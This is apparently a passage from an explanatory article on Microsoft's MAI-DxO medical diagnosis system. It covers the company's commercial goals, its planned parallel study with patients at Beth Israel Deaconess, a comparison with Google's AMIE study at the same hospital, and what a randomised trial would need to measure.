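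### What does Microsoft hope to sell?

Microsoft has a commercial reason to present the study as the start of something much larger. Suleyman told TechCrunch that over the next few years the company needs the most advanced products for clinical decision support. He suggested the focus on health could set Microsoft apart from other leading AI companies.

In 2025 he also saw the tool as a step toward high-quality medical advice for users of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and its search engine, Bing, as Shibu (2025) reported for Entrepreneur in *Microsoft Claims Its AI Is Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Patients*. Many of those users would have nothing seriously wrong with them, so false alarms would matter even more than in a hospital.

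In November 2025 Microsoft formed a superintelligence team, led by Suleyman, that would start with medical diagnosis, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Launches Superintelligent Medical AI Initiative* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI risks and incidents.

The model Microsoft is training with the Mayo Clinic is the most concrete part of the plan. Euronews' *Microsoft y Mayo Clinic crean una nueva IA segura para la salud* (2026) covered the partnership in early June. Unlike MAI-DxO, the new model would be a base model made for healthcare. Suleyman told TechCrunch that it would let Microsoft make very large advances, with MAI-DxO as part of the underlying infrastructure.

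Mayo Clinic announced that it would first use the model in its own hospitals, where staff can keep testing and improving it "through real-world use". This plan closely resembles Suleyman's flywheel. It also gives Microsoft feedback from doctors who are treating patients, which SDBench can't provide. In the same announcement, Suleyman said, "Frontier medical intelligence is around the corner."

Suleyman's enthusiasm is long-standing. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he and King started its health division after Google DeepMind bought King's start-up, Hark, the following year. King followed him to Microsoft in 2024. Suleyman described the two of them to TechCrunch as true believers, and a sympathetic reader can take this history as a sign that they care about medicine for its own sake. It is also a good reason to want the next evaluation to come from someone else. Doctors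 at Mayo and Beth Israel Deaconess will soon know Microsoft's medical AI better than almost any other outsiders, but their employers are now Microsoft's partners.

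## How will the system be tested on real patients?

Microsoft plans to run MAI-DxO alongside the ordinary care of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess who agree to take part, and to compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This should show how well MAI-DxO diagnoses real patients, but probably not whether it improves their health, because the doctors apparently won't use its advice.

The *Science* paper has no evidence about patients' health because the researchers used only written cases. EconoTimes noted that the simulations did not establish the quality of treatment either. Microsoft's team wrote in 2025, "We need evidence drawn from real clinical environments" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

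### From a correct diagnosis to a healthier patient

A correct diagnosis helps only if a doctor sees it in time, believes it and acts on it, and the treatment works. Michigan Public described an OpenAI model that correctly suggested lupus in a patient with heart trouble. The hospital had already treated that patient, so the model's answer couldn't affect the treatment.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) note in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that two older diagnostic programs, DXplain and Isabel, performed about as well as expert consensus but had little effect on patient care.

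In their own study, they tested a newer system, AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviewed patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic before an appointment. They sent each doctor the transcript and a summary. Doctors returned surveys about 60 of the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment.

| What the doctors reported | Visits |
|---|---|
| Returned a survey | 60 |
| Had a chance to read AMIE's notes | 44 |
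| Found the notes helpful for preparing | 33 |
| Trusted the information | 28 |
| Thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did | 25 |

Doctors missed the notes in 16 visits, partly because research staff had to email them separately from the clinic's records. An emergency doctor with only minutes to decide could miss advice even more easily.

Doctors can dismiss a diagnostic system's good advice or accept its bad advice. The physicians who supervised AMIE's chats warned about relying on it too much and anchoring on its suggestions. AMIE's confidence would have been a poor guide to when to trust it, since Brodeur and colleagues found that this confidence rose during conversations but was not linked to accuracy. MAI-DxO is a different system, but it also uses its certainty to decide when to commit to a diagnosis, so researchers should check whether that certainty is linked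 to accuracy.

Doctors who trust the advice may still be unable to act on it, for example if the patient refuses a biopsy. They may also act on it and make things worse. The survey asked whether AMIE had changed the doctors' behaviour, not whether the change was an improvement.

The last step is treatment. Some diseases have no good treatment, and many minor illnesses clear up without any. A diagnosis doctors would have reached the next morning may also make little difference.

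### What Microsoft has announced

The fullest description of the planned study is in King's interview with TechCrunch. According to Сизов, ordinary care will include triage (sorting patients by urgency), a specialist consultation, tests, treatment and a decision about whether the patient can safely go home. EconoTimes reports that the doctors' evaluations will be independent, which suggests that the doctors won't see MAI-DxO's advice first.

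If specialists do take part, the study could provide the comparison with a hospital team that SDBench lacked.

Reports differ on where the study will take place. Reuters describes it as a test of triage in emergency department waiting rooms, while Сизов mentions various hospital settings and 박 emergency departments and hospitals. The waiting room is probably one of several locations. Triage would be a new task for the system. A triage nurse has to decide which patients can't wait, often without knowing what disease they have, and SDBench doesn't score that.

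The Ukrainian version of King's remarks uses the same term for two settings he was contrasting, probably emergency departments and urgent care. In the United States, urgent care means prompt appointments for problems that aren't emergencies.

Reports conflict on whether the study has begun. King described it in the future tense, so the most likely explanation is that the partnership had begun by late October but the patient study had not. There seems to have been no news of a first patient by early December.

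The news reports don't give the number of patients, the dates or the endpoints (the results researchers commit in advance to measuring). They also don't mention a registration, a public record of a study's plan that makes it harder to change the endpoints after seeing the data. Google's partners registered the AMIE study on ClinicalTrials.gov, with endpoints that included how often supervisors had to end a chat.

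### What can a parallel study establish?

The biggest advantage of running MAI-DxO alongside ordinary care is that researchers can measure false alarms, because many people in an emergency department, unlike the patients in the journal cases, have nothing seriously wrong with them. MAI-DxO will also have to work with patients who forget things, ramble or hide their drinking. In two of the AMIE chats, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason on file for the appointment.

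The design is also fairly safe, because researchers can find out how often the system is wrong before any doctor relies on it.

Evaluating how MAI-DxO orders tests will be harder. If it recommends a scan that the hospital's doctors don't order, there will be no result to give it, whereas in the simulation the Gatekeeper could invent one. The researchers could give it the results of whatever the doctors ordered, but then it would benefit from their judgement. They could also stop after the interview, as Google did with AMIE. Either way, the study would leave out much of what MAI-DxO did in the simulation, including most of what the cost claims are based on.

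Someone also has to decide who was right when the system and the doctors disagree. In the AMIE study, three internists reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment. Even then, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. If a doctor diagnoses a virus, the AI suggests something else, and the patient recovers without further tests, the records will support the doctor's diagnosis even if it was wrong.

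A parallel study can't measure the effect on patients' health because every patient gets ordinary care. If MAI-DxO identifies a disease that the doctors missed, researchers can record the miss, but they can only estimate what would have happened if the doctors had known. Researchers might also feel obliged to warn the doctors about a suspected heart attack, which would help the patient but make the comparison less clear. Recruiting more patients wouldn't make the effect measurable, because there would still be no group whose doctors routinely used MAI-DxO's advice.

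### What did Google find at the same hospital?

Google's study went further than Microsoft's plan because doctors received the AI's notes before seeing the patient. Google Research called the study a first step beyond synthetic scenarios. *The Lancet* published it in October 2026, after the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues appeared in March.

The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. Сизов writes that it took place in emergency departments, but this looks like another translation error, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer.

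Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their symptoms, then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched the patient's screen over a video call throughout each chat, ready to step in if there was a risk of harm, or if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those then saw a doctor. The supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. According to the preprint, they added or corrected something three times. One correction concerned a past operation that AMIE had placed in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

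None of the 100 chats was stopped for safety reasons, which is encouraging, but 100 is too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of chats needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

AMIE's top diagnosis matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases. The final diagnosis was among its top three in 75% of cases and somewhere on its list in 90%. These figures aren't comparable with MAI-DxO's 83%, because AMIE could only ask questions, while MAI-DxO could also order tests.

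Physicians who didn't know which answers came from AMIE rated its lists of diagnoses about as highly as the doctors'. They also found its care plans similarly safe and appropriate, but less practical and less cost-effective. The researchers had not shown those plans to the patients or their doctors.

In earlier simulations, AMIE had done better than primary care doctors. That lead disappeared with real patients, partly because the doctors could now examine people and read their records, and many had also read AMIE's notes. Doctors will have most of those advantages in Microsoft's study too, so MAI-DxO's lead could easily shrink.

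Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's leaders, announced the *Lancet* paper on Google's blog under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The preprint offers some support for this, as doctors said in interviews that they built rapport faster with patients who had used AMIE. But these were the ten doctors who had seen the most patients in the study, and there was no comparison group, as Live Well News points out. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the research.

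### Will Microsoft's study be the largest of its kind?

King told TechCrunch that he expects Microsoft's study to be larger than a rival's. Sizov reports the remark straight after describing Google's AMIE study. If King meant that study, Microsoft needs only about 100 patients to pass it. Emergency department records in the MIMIC database average about 130 stays a day at Beth Israel Deaconess. If one patient in ten agreed to take part, Microsoft could pass Google's total in little more than a week.

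The claim is harder to judge if "kind" means any study of medical chatbots with real patients. Brodeur and colleagues cite other such studies, on health advice lines, in online appointments and before visits to specialists, and some may have been much larger than the AMIE study. Microsoft has not said how many patients it will recruit, so King's statement is still only a forecast.

King also expects to have very convincing evidence by the end of the study that such systems could be used more widely. A large parallel study could provide good evidence about accuracy and rare errors, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt the system would still need to know what happens when doctors use it.

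### What would a trial need to measure?

The most direct test would be a trial that randomly assigns which doctors see MAI-DxO's advice. Randomising whole shifts or teams would probably be better than randomising individual patients, because a doctor who learns something from the system while treating one patient may use it on another.

The researchers would then compare deaths, serious illnesses that doctors missed, unplanned returns to hospital, and harm from unnecessary tests or treatment. They should also record each doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing the advice. If patients did no better, these records would help show whether the doctors had ignored good suggestions, followed bad ones, or already been right.

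Such a trial would have to be far larger than Google's study. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of emergency patients have to come back because doctors missed something, and that MAI-DxO cuts this to 4%. Researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomised by shift rather than by patient.

The trial should ideally have a third group of doctors who get advice from the base model without Microsoft's panel. On the simulated emergency cases, MAI-DxO was barely more accurate than GPT-5 alone, so a hospital might get the same benefit from the simpler system.
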